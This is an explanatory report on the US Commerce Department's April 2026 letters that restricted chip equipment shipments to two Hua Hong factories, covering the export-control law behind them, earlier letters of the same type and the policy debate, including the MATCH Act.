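# The April 2026 US order to halt chip equipment shipments to Hua Hong

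## What the Commerce Department ordered in April 2026

In late April 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent individual letters to several makers of chip factory equipment, ordering them to stop certain shipments to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed that the two factories might make China's most advanced chips, which include AI processors. Neither the department nor any recipient has published a letter, so almost all public information about the order comes from a single news report.

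On 28 April 2026, Reuters broke the news that the Commerce Department had sent letters to "at least a handful" of companies in the week of 20 April, citing two people familiar with the matter. The letters set new restrictions on tools and other materials bound for two Hua Hong facilities. Reuters identified these as Fab 6, a chip factory in Shanghai, and a site known as 8a, apparently still under construction. The department also wanted to stop shipments to Huali Microelectronics, the Hua Hong group's contract chipmaking business. Six weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Huali was getting ready to make 7-nanometre chips, which only one other Chinese company could do.

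The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tells a named company that particular exports now need a licence. "Halt" is a slightly loose word for this, because the company may still apply for a licence, though it can't ship those exports until BIS grants one.

### How firm the account is

The evidence for the letters' existence, rough date and target comes from the same two people, whom Freifeld did not name. The list of recipients is less certain. Freifeld described Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading American toolmakers, only as "among those believed to have received a letter". A source who had seen the address list would have been certain, so the two people probably knew about the department's action without knowing everyone it had written to. The three companies are still obvious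 candidates, since the department sent them letters of the same type in 2022. Some other claims in the report have even less support, such as the possible loss of billions of dollars in sales, which came from only one of the two people.

Reuters also seems to have softened its wording. Telecom Live's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments to Hua Hong* reprints what looks like an earlier version, in which the department wrote to "numerous" companies about facilities that officials believed "will make" China's most sophisticated chips. The fuller text says "multiple" companies and facilities that "may make" such chips. The weaker wording is the one to rely on, and it describes a suspicion rather than a plan that officials think they know about.

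Other outlets ran the story within about a day, but none counts as a second source. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed the Reuters text almost word for word. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) summarised the Reuters report and added market figures and political background from another news site.

A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters. Hua Hong, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had not responded by publication. Neither had Huawei, the Chinese technology company that sources described as a future customer of the factories, nor SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The department could easily have denied the story if it were false, so its decision not to comment is modest evidence that the letters are real, but not evidence of what they contain.

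The public has not seen the text of the letters, a list of the restricted items or a full list of the companies that got a letter. "Certain tool shipments" could mean every machine bound for the two sites, or only machines above some technical threshold. "Other materials" could mean spare parts, or the gases and chemicals that a fab uses every day. Losing these supplies would affect a working fab much sooner than losing new machines. Freifeld did not report whether the companies' engineers may keep servicing installed equipment, or how BIS will treat licence applications. It is also unclear whether the letters cover shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Reuters that the order must cover them if it is to have any effect, which suggests that the coverage is not publicly known.

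Confirmation has been hard to find since. KLA completed its quarterly report for January to March 2026 after 27 April, by which time any letter should have arrived. The report's account of export controls covers US rules from October 2022 to late 2025 and does not mention a letter about Hua Hong. It warns that the department may "impose other end use or end user export restrictions", but KLA could have written that whether or not it had received a letter. The omission proves little, because the quarter ended about three weeks before the letters went out and KLA may have judged the matter too small to tell investors about.

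Beijing's public complaints do not settle the matter either. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports that a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson accused the United States on 4 June of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security. The spokesperson was answering a question about a different US measure, one to close chip-related "regulatory loopholes", and did not mention Hua Hong.

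### Foundries, nodes and tools

Hua Hong is a foundry business, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, but the name covers more than one company and news reports often confuse them. Hua Hong Group is a state-owned group in Shanghai. Within it, Hua Hong Semiconductor is the foundry company listed on a stock exchange, and it makes mainly older generations of chip. Huali is the part of the group that Reuters linked to 7-nanometre production. The Standard's reprint, for example, put the stock code 1347 after Hua Hong's name. That code belongs to Hua Hong Semiconductor, but Fab 6 appears on Huali's website.

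"7-nanometre" refers to a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers indicate newer generations with smaller transistors, the switches that do a chip's work. The number once matched a physical length but no longer does. The finest wires on a typical 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre. Huali's website lists Fab 6's technology as 28/22 nanometres, several generations behind 7. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry, has reached 2 nanometres, which heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* counts as three full generations ahead of 7.

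A fab builds its chips in layers on a wafer, and the wafer goes through much the same loop for each layer:

- A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material.
- A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film.
- An etching tool cuts away the film wherever the developed coating leaves it bare.
- Inspection and measuring tools look for defects and check that the new layer lines up with the one below.

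At some stages an ion implanter also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. An advanced chip must go through the loop dozens of times, and a fault in an early layer can ruin everything built on top of it. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab pays for the whole wafer however many chips work, so a low yield raises the cost of each chip it can sell.

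The three American companies sell equipment for different steps in this loop. Lam Research makes deposition and etching equipment. Applied Materials makes a wider range, including deposition, etching and ion implantation equipment. KLA sells mainly inspection and measurement equipment, and wafer inspection alone brought in $1.74 billion in the March 2026 quarter, 51% of its revenue. All three depend heavily on Chinese customers, most visibly Lam, which got 34% of its revenue from China in the same quarter (Lam Research, 2026). None of the three is a major supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the dominant maker of those machines.

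That gap in the American range matters less than it might seem because of how a fab makes 7-nanometre chips without the best lithography. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. Chinese foundries use older immersion deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In a single exposure, these machines cannot print lines much closer together than about 76 to 80 nanometres, roughly twice the spacing that the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip require.

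Engineers can make patterns finer than a lithography machine can print by using multiple patterning. In one common version, the machine first prints lines at a wider spacing. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin film, and an etching tool removes the film from the tops but leaves it on the sides. A second etch removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This doubles the density of the pattern, and the fab can repeat the procedure to double it again. Each doubling adds deposition, etching and inspection steps, for which Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA supply machines. A US order can therefore hurt a 7-nanometre project even if it doesn't cover lithography machines. That Huali works in exactly this way is an inference. Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had developed its process, according to the version of the March story in Dawn, a Pakistani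 newspaper.

Washington cares about this node because of AI. Training or running a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which an AI chip performs in thousands of circuits working in parallel. A newer node fits more of those circuits into the same area and uses less electricity for each operation. Chips made at 7 nanometres are well behind the best available (Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is a 7-nanometre chip), but they are good enough for serious AI work if a buyer can get many of them. SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make them when Reuters wrote about Huali in March. According to other people who spoke to Freifeld, Huawei intended to move production of some of its AI chips from SMIC to Hua Hong, so Huali would give China's main AI chip designer a second supplier.

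Huali planned to start with capacity for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is small compared with TSMC's total output, which heise online puts at around 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new processes.

### US controls on chipmaking tools since 2022

The policy behind the April letters began in 2022, when the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA restricting shipments to advanced factories in China, and to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD restricting exports of their top AI chips. In October 2022 BIS published general rules on both subjects. For processors, the strictest controls applied from roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation onward, so they did not cover a factory working at 28 nanometres. The rules also limited what American citizens and companies could do to help advanced Chinese fabs, even with goods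 that fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on export licences for goods, software and technology. BIS revised the package in October 2023, partly to stop companies from working around it. Fortune (2024) reported that, despite the controls, SMIC had used US equipment to make the advanced processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Washington was by then pressing the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to tighten their own controls, and some of them resisted.

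Since then the US has tightened some controls and loosened others. In December 2024 and January 2025 BIS added more companies to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and redefined which memory chips count as advanced. In September 2025 it extended the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by organisations on the list, but two months later it suspended that rule until November 2026. Washington also began to let Nvidia sell its second-most-powerful AI chips to China. BIS announced that Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history, over ion implanters that Applied shipped in 2021 and 2022 to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In April 2026, the month of the Hua Hong letters, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that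 would name Hua Hong as a restricted company and press allies to align with US controls, as TrendForce noted. By June the administration had paused adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026), which relayed another Reuters report.

### What supporters and critics disagree about

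Much of the argument over the April order depends on facts that are hard to establish from outside. The order applies the 2022 policy to a new site if the two factories make 7-nanometre chips or soon will, but it blocks trade that the policy deliberately allowed if they make only older chips. Hua Hong may also be able to buy equivalent machines from Japanese, European or Chinese makers, in which case the American companies would lose sales with little harm to China. Nobody has published a firm figure for those sales. The department sent its letters only weeks before President Donald Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing, which left doubt about whether Washington meant to keep the restriction or offer to lift it in return for concessions.

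## How a letter to one company can stop exports

Most goods leave the United States without an export licence. Whether the EAR require one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An is-informed letter adds a licence requirement for the company it is sent to.

### The authority behind the letters

The power to send these letters comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Act directs the president to control exports, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) is one of the rules that implement it.

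Part 744 of the EAR covers risky buyers and uses. Many of its sections bar unlicensed exports if the exporter knows the item is for a certain use, such as a nuclear weapons programme. These sections also let BIS require a licence regardless of what the exporter knows. BIS can do this by "specific notice", meaning a letter, or by public notice such as the Entity List, according to its training slides, *Part 744 End-Use/End-User Controls, Entity List*.

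For chip factories the main provision is section 744.23, which covers end uses involving supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Freifeld did not report which clause the April letters cite, but paragraph (b) of this section fits them best. It lets BIS tell a person that they need a licence to send "any item subject to the EAR" to a certain end user, because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a use the section restricts, such as making advanced chips in China. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give individual notice. The notice may be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days.

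An individual notice binds only the person who receives it, but that person need not be American. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* counts any firm as a "person", and "item" covers goods, software and technology. A letter could therefore cover process gases, spare parts or repair instructions as well as machines. The item must still be "subject to the EAR", a category that covers goods in the United States, American-made goods abroad, and some foreign-made goods with enough American content or technology. How these rules apply to sales by the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries matters a great deal for Hua Hong.

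Paragraph (b) has no grace period. If goods are already on their way, section 744.1, *General provisions*, bars an exporter who receives such a notice from sending them any further without a licence. However, that section lists the clauses to which it applies, and the version last updated in November 2024 does not include 744.23(b). The omission may be a drafting oversight, and BIS could presumably address it in the letter itself, so relying on it would be risky for a company with a machine at sea.

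An is-informed letter creates a legal duty, but BIS also sends milder letters that are easy to confuse with it. In July 2024 BIS published guidance on "supplier list" letters, "red flag" letters and requests under a programme called Project Guardian. *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that these ask a company to voluntarily stop dealing with a customer or to make more checks before it ships.

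### Applying for a licence, and shipping without one

The letter sets out which items or activities need a licence, how to apply and how BIS will judge applications. The standard can range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024). The company then applies through BIS's online system. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application, and interagency committees settle disagreements.

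Section 744.23 sets its own standards for these decisions. BIS considers the level of technology, the customer, the exporter's compliance plans and "contract sanctity", or whether a contract should be honoured despite a new restriction. If the buyer is headquartered in China, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome.

As an exception, BIS reviews a licence application case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and does not need a licence under the section. A toolmaker seeking to supply Hua Hong could therefore argue that a Japanese machine would do the same job and that refusing the American one would achieve nothing. Hua Hong's ability to replace the blocked tools thus matters legally as well as commercially, unless the letters set a stricter standard.

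When BIS intends to refuse a license, it sends the applicant an "intent to deny" letter with its reasons. The refusal takes effect 45 days later unless BIS accepts a reason the applicant gives against it. Section 744.23 does not require BIS to set an end date for the restriction itself.

A recipient that ships without the licence breaks the EAR even if the buyer turns out to be harmless. Under the 2018 Act, the civil penalty for each violation can reach twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of more than $300,000, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Chipmaking machines often cost millions of dollars each, so civil penalties can be very large. Applied Materials, for example, settled for $252 million.

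### Why the general rule left room for a letter

By April 2026, Section 744.23 already restricted exports to advanced Chinese fabs. Paragraph (a) requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even screws and tubing, if the exporter knows the item will help develop or produce chips at a "facility" in China where "production" of "advanced-node" chips occurs. Each quoted term leaves some room for doubt.

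BIS counts a chip as advanced-node if it meets any of these tests:

- It is a logic chip, such as a processor, with non-planar transistors or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less.
- It is a NAND memory chip, the kind used for storage, with at least 128 layers.
- It is a DRAM chip, the kind used for working memory, with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon per die.

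The logic test, which is the one that matters for Hua Hong, counts a chip as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or a node number of 16 or below. A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon, while the usual non-planar design has a raised fin with the switch's control electrode wrapped around it. A chip with a node number above 16 can still count as advanced if it uses fins, as Intel's 22-nanometre process did. Most foundries' 28- and 22-nanometre processes are planar and fall outside the definition, while a 7-nanometre process falls within it.

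A "facility" is a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a campus with 14-nanometre work in one building and 28-nanometre work in another, and treats each building as a separate facility. If one building has both an advanced line and an older one, the control applies to the whole building. A company can therefore keep an unrestricted fab next to a restricted one if the two are really separate. Under its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS treats buildings connected by a bridge or tunnel as one facility unless it has confirmed in an advisory opinion that the connected site isn't advanced.

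The word "production" is harder to apply. The EAR define "development" as everything before serial production, including prototypes and pilot lines. In its guidance on the 2023 rules, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), BIS said that "facility" includes research fabs that may not make chips in volume. A commenter then asked whether "production" occurs at a fab that makes only prototypes and can't do serial production. BIS did not answer, and invited the commenter to send more details. The same question could arise for a fab that is still preparing a 7-nanometre process. The rule is even harder to apply to a building site, because it covers places where production "occurs".

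The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so an exporter can't protect itself by having its sales staff tell customers not to discuss what they plan to make.

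An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a fab in China makes chips but not whether they are advanced. In that case, the requirement covers a narrower set of items, namely the production equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the US control list. This set includes most chipmaking machines, so the general rule lets a toolmaker ship them without a licence only if it has good grounds to believe that the fab does not make advanced chips.

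A letter closes this gap because paragraph (b) requires only that BIS see an unacceptable risk. BIS does not have to prove that the fab has started advanced production or that the toolmaker knew about it. It can act on information that no exporter has, and before a factory is finished.

The general rule may already have covered some of the Hua Hong shipments. By March 2026 Reuters had reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process, and BIS expects companies to check public information. A cautious toolmaker might have stopped to apply for a licence or ask BIS for an opinion, while another could have kept shipping and cited Huali's website and the customer's assurances. The letters removed that choice for the companies that received them.

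### One order, before and after a letter

Suppose an American toolmaker has an order for ten etching machines from a fab in Shanghai. The fab's website lists only 28/22-nanometre production. Some advanced machines need a licence for export to China no matter who buys them, but these do not.

Before any letter arrives, the toolmaker checks the website, its own market data and a signed statement from the customer about how it will use the machines. All three indicate planar 28-nanometre chips. Under BIS's guidance, a company that sees no "red flags" may rely on what its customer says and has no general duty to investigate, so the toolmaker can ship without a licence.

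Now suppose the toolmaker's engineers notice that a 28-nanometre line of this size would need only about six such machines, and that the extra four would make sense if the fab planned to use multiple patterning. BIS's list of red flags includes a non-advanced fab ordering equipment designed for advanced production that it would not otherwise need. The list also includes knowledge that the customer intends to make restricted chips, and a customer that advertised advanced capability before October 2022. Even if these etching machines suit both kinds of production, the size of the order is suspicious, and the toolmaker has to investigate it.

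The fab might show that it is expanding its 28-nanometre line and needs all ten machines. If the explanation is credible, the sale can go ahead. If the toolmaker still can't tell what the fab makes, it needs a licence under the rule for fabs whose node is unknown. If the toolmaker ships despite an unexplained red flag, BIS may later conclude that it had "knowledge" when it shipped. The engineers' suspicions count too, because BIS can treat what an employee knows as the company's knowledge.

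Then the toolmaker receives a letter that names the fab and covers etching machines. It can no longer clear the order by investigating, because it now needs a licence regardless of what the website, the customer's statement or an inspection shows. It must hold the ten machines and apply for a licence, and it can use its evidence about the 28-nanometre line to support the application. Shipping any of the machines without a licence would break the rules, even if that machine were never used to make advanced chips.

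A competitor that makes a similar machine but has received no letter may still be able to ship. Once the press reports that BIS has blocked sales to the fab, however, that report is a red flag. The competitor would then have to find a good explanation for it or treat the fab as one whose node it doesn't know. News of a letter can therefore restrain companies that never received it, though less reliably than a letter of their own.

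### Earlier letters and what became of them

BIS has used these letters against China's chip industry since at least 2020, with varying results.

| Recipients and date | Exports that needed a licence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US suppliers of SMIC, September 2020 | Certain items for SMIC | BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 |
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | Top AI chips for China | General rule in October 2022 |
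| Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, 2022 | Equipment for advanced Chinese fabs | General rule in October 2022 |
| TSMC, November 2024 | Advanced chips for Chinese AI customers | General rule on checks by foundries in January 2025 |
| Nvidia, April 2025 | H20 AI chips for China | BIS began to grant licences in August 2025 |
| Chip design software companies, May 2025 | Design software for China | BIS withdrew the restrictions in July 2025 |

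The SMIC letters cited a risk that exports would end up in military use, and SMIC denied any military ties. Less than three months later, BIS replaced this private restriction with a public listing that applied to every exporter. The listing was strictest for equipment needed only for processes at 10 nanometres and below.

The 2022 letters were an early version of the general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which applied similar limits across the industry. The rule appeared about six weeks after Nvidia received its letter.

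TSMC told the Commerce Department that a chip from its factories had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was on the Entity List. The department responded by sending TSMC a letter about its other Chinese customers for AI chips. This is the clearest example of a letter to a foreign company about goods from its foreign factories. Two months later, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out checking procedures for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips.

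Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the published limits for China, but in April 2025 the government told the company by letter that it needed a licence because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. In July it said that the government had promised to grant licences. Officials then arranged for the government to receive 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales, although the restriction had been based on national security.

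In late May 2025 BIS sent a wider wave of letters affecting chip design software, some chemicals and machinery. It was still sending them when Export Compliance Daily published *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). A trade consultant told the publication that BIS was also suspending existing licences, including some that let foreign employees work with controlled technology. About five weeks later the department lifted the restrictions on design software as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

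In the cases up to 2024, a public measure followed within months, while the two from 2025 ended in concessions. Freifeld likewise reported that the Trump administration has used the letters fairly often but hasn't always turned them into regulations. The sample is small and probably skewed, because a letter becomes known only if a recipient or an official talks about it. BIS may have sent many others that stayed in force for years unnoticed. The known cases give no firm basis for assuming that the Hua Hong letters will become a rule.

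### Objections to governing by letter

Many complaints about these letters concern unequal treatment. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer named Fischer complained that the letters cover items that are not on the control list and do not treat everyone equally. A company that gets a letter can lose an order to a competitor that sells the same product but didn't get one. BIS can reduce the problem by writing to all the main suppliers, and it apparently wrote to several in April. But BIS has to know who the suppliers are, and one that sells valves or chemicals may be harder to identify than Applied Materials.

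BIS doesn't publish the letters, which makes the unfairness harder to detect. A company without a letter can't easily learn what its competitors may sell. Investors can't either, unless the recipient tells them by choice or because securities law requires it. Nvidia, for example, disclosed the H20 restriction within days.

The usual defence of secrecy is that it protects intelligence. If officials learned about a fab's plans from an informant or an intercepted message, a detailed public explanation could expose the source. This is a good reason to withhold the evidence, but a weaker one to hide the restriction itself. When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, it publishes the name and a short reason without revealing its intelligence. Hua Hong's 7-nanometre project was already in the news, so a public notice about Fab 6 would have revealed little to the company about what US officials knew.

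Letters also bypass public comment, though the usual alternative, a published rule, can take effect before BIS has considered the public's comments. BIS issued the October 2022 controls this way, as an "interim final rule". Comments can still change such a rule afterwards. For example, BIS later narrowed a restriction in section 744.23 on supplying China's own toolmakers so that it no longer covered basic items such as screws and tubing. Outsiders cannot point out such a problem in a letter they have never seen. The recipient can, but it will argue for its own interests rather than those of other suppliers or customers.

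Speed is a better argument for letters. Once officials have agreed on a restriction, BIS can impose it with a phone call and a letter two days later. A long public process would give the buyer time to stockpile machines, which is a serious risk when a fab is under construction and placing large orders. But published rules can also take effect quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 16 November 2026) reported on a new interim final rule about AI chips for overseas data centres. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A letter saves time mostly in drafting, because a general rule needs definitions and exceptions that will work for thousands of companies.

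A letter can also be more precise. BIS could have covered a fab that lists 28/22-nanometre production by lowering the threshold in the general rule, but that would also have restricted many Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. With a letter, it could name two buildings. An Entity List entry could also have been narrow, and it would have bound every exporter. But it normally requires a vote by a committee of several departments, and it would have been a public act against a state-owned Chinese company shortly before a presidential summit. The letters were easier to send and will be easier to withdraw. This is useful if the evidence changes, but it also makes it easier to trade a security measure for something unrelated.

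A company that thinks BIS has made a mistake has few ways to challenge the decision. It can appeal some administrative actions under the EAR, but the appeal goes to the head of BIS. If a case reaches court, BIS has procedures to protect national security information. The larger obstacle is the 2018 Act, which exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge US agencies. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied that exemption to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that wanted to get off the Entity List. The court still considered whether the Commerce Department had clearly exceeded its legal powers, but found the company unlikely to succeed on that ground.

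The same reasoning would probably apply to a letter. A toolmaker could bring a constitutional claim, or argue that BIS had acted outside the statute, but it would struggle to win by showing that officials had misjudged a factory. It would also be suing an agency whose permission it needs for other sales. The practical remedy for most recipients is therefore to apply for a licence and try to persuade BIS in private.

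## The case for the halt and for going further

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Freifeld that the letters were "an overdue and welcome first step". He had warned Congress about Huali five months earlier in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his written testimony to a House subcommittee. The testimony cites Huali's 7-nanometre project and lists the company among worrying Chinese chip companies that were missing from the Entity List. It also sets out in full the argument for cutting off such a fab. McGuire is not a neutral judge of these controls. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, then returned to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term.

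### From military power to a fab in Shanghai

The argument begins with the military uses of advanced chips. McGuire mentions autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, wrote *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), published the day after the Reuters story. He writes that SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC are key suppliers to the Chinese military, including for supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons.

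Hua Hong is not among Burnham's examples. Its military connection is mainly through Huawei, which the US has designated a Chinese military company and which reportedly plans to have Hua Hong make some of its AI chips. Burnham adds that in November 2025 the Pentagon reportedly considered putting Hua Hong on its list of such companies. The evidence about Hua Hong is therefore thin, though a supporter could answer that AI chips are general-purpose, so a chip made for a commercial data centre can also be used for military work.

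The case also rests on the claim that manufacturing limits China's supply of AI chips. Washington restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but that achieves little if China can make its own. In late 2025 McGuire estimated that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one. Based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, he expected the figure to fall to 4% by the end of 2027. A Chinese buyer would then need 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, before counting the cost of connecting them. The weaker each chip is, the more China's AI capacity depends on how many 7-nanometre wafers its fabs can process.

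Those fabs depend on foreign machines. Equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron hold 80–85% of the world market for it. McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably manage 90-nanometre chips, which first reached the market in 2004. This part of the argument is going out of date fastest. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) wrote in October that leading Chinese chipmakers might receive a home-built immersion lithography machine before the end of the year, but judged the new machines not yet ready for production.

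A second 7-nanometre producer would raise the limit on China's output, perhaps by more than the few thousand wafers a month that Huali plans to make. SMIC's most advanced fab is cut off from all US technology, according to McGuire. Hua Hong was not on the Entity List, so before the letters it could buy many American machines for a fab that its website describes as 28/22-nanometre. If Huali's 7-nanometre process works, Huawei would gain a supplier with better access to equipment than SMIC has.

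Supporters want BIS to act early because export licensing gives it most of its power before delivery. Once a machine is in the fab, the US can block spare parts and repairs but can't take the machine back. Chinese buyers seem to understand this. They bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, which McGuire calls stockpiling. If BIS waited for proof that a fab was making 7-nanometre chips, most of the equipment would already have arrived. The risk of acting sooner is that BIS may misjudge what the fab will make.

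McGuire cites China's fall from two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 to three by late 2025 as evidence that tool controls work. He also argues that China had stalled at 7 nanometres partly because it could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines. That is plausible, but it supports denying the whole country a machine that only one company makes more than it supports stopping shipments to two facilities. China was still buying plenty of other equipment, including more than $20 billion worth from the three American toolmakers in 2024.

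### Why supporters want more than two buildings

McGuire's condition was that the order also cover the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. He had testified that, until December 2024, such subsidiaries could sell certain equipment to some blacklisted Chinese fabs without a licence, even though their parent companies could not. BIS then extended its controls to many foreign-made machines, but for machines that do not already need a licence for all of China, the extension applies only to advanced fabs that BIS has marked on the Entity List. Letters that bound only the parent companies could have let their subsidiaries sell Hua Hong equipment that the parents could not.

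A broader complaint is that controls on single fabs are easy to get around. Backers of a bill now before Congress worry that Hua Hong and other Chinese chipmakers could buy equipment for older plants and later move it to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. McGuire describes other weak points, writing that some unlisted fabs linked to Huawei stand across the street from listed ones, and that new SMIC fabs publicly described as 28-nanometre are working on more advanced processes. He cites no sources for these examples, so they are hard to check.

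The House Select Committee on China investigated tool sales in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan October 2025 report that McGuire endorses in full. He says the committee found that five fabs now under comprehensive US controls were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Some of those sales may have been legal at the time, since the finding concerns fabs that are "currently" restricted. If so, the finding would still help the committee's case, because BIS would have restricted the fabs only after they had bought a great deal of equipment.

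One remedy is to apply export controls to whole companies. McGuire asked the Commerce Department to list all parents, subsidiaries and affiliates of China's leading chipmakers and to refuse licences for them. If BIS treated Hua Hong this way, a toolmaker would no longer have to work out whether a machine was going to Fab 6, Fab 8a or an old plant in the same city.

McGuire would prefer a countrywide ban on exports to China of every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that chipmakers use for advanced chips. The seller always knows what size of wafer its machine takes but may not know what the customer will make. Such a ban would make the dispute over Fab 6's real purpose largely irrelevant.

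It would also affect far more than AI chips, because most fabs working at 90 nanometres or below use 300-millimetre tools. McGuire sees that as an advantage. He cites a projection that China's share of the world's older chips, meaning 28 nanometres and above, will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and he fears that other countries will come to depend on China for them. This argument about supply chains needs a separate defence, because someone could accept the case for stopping a 7-nanometre fab and still see no reason to stop a factory that makes chips for washing machines.

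### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, combines a ban on whole companies with a narrower ban on all of China. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators followed on 8 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April in a batch of more than 20 export control bills, The Next Web reported. The Commerce Department sent its Hua Hong letters the same week, possibly by coincidence.

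The bill's sponsors want to treat every fab run by five Chinese companies as a "covered facility". The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) names the five as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, "including all subsidiaries and affiliates", and describes the restrictions as similar to those of the Entity List. For Hua Hong, this would go well beyond the April letters because it would include fabs that make only older chips. The bill's opening section names Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, as one of the firms trying to make advanced chips. It does not mention Huali, which would presumably be covered as an affiliate.

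As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) also covers foreign-made items with any controlled American content, and items containing a chip presumably made with American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking machine fits that description, including those from the toolmakers' overseas factories, so the bill would largely meet McGuire's condition.

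The country-wide ban is much narrower than the one he proposed. It first covered immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, according to the Office of Representative Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. An amendment removed the etch tools, Tom's Hardware reported, leaving only immersion lithography machines, which ASML and Nikon of Japan supply. The amended country-wide ban therefore falls on Dutch and Japanese companies, while Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA would lose sales mainly from the restrictions on covered facilities. Ricketts's office also describes an exception for plants in China that American or allied companies control.

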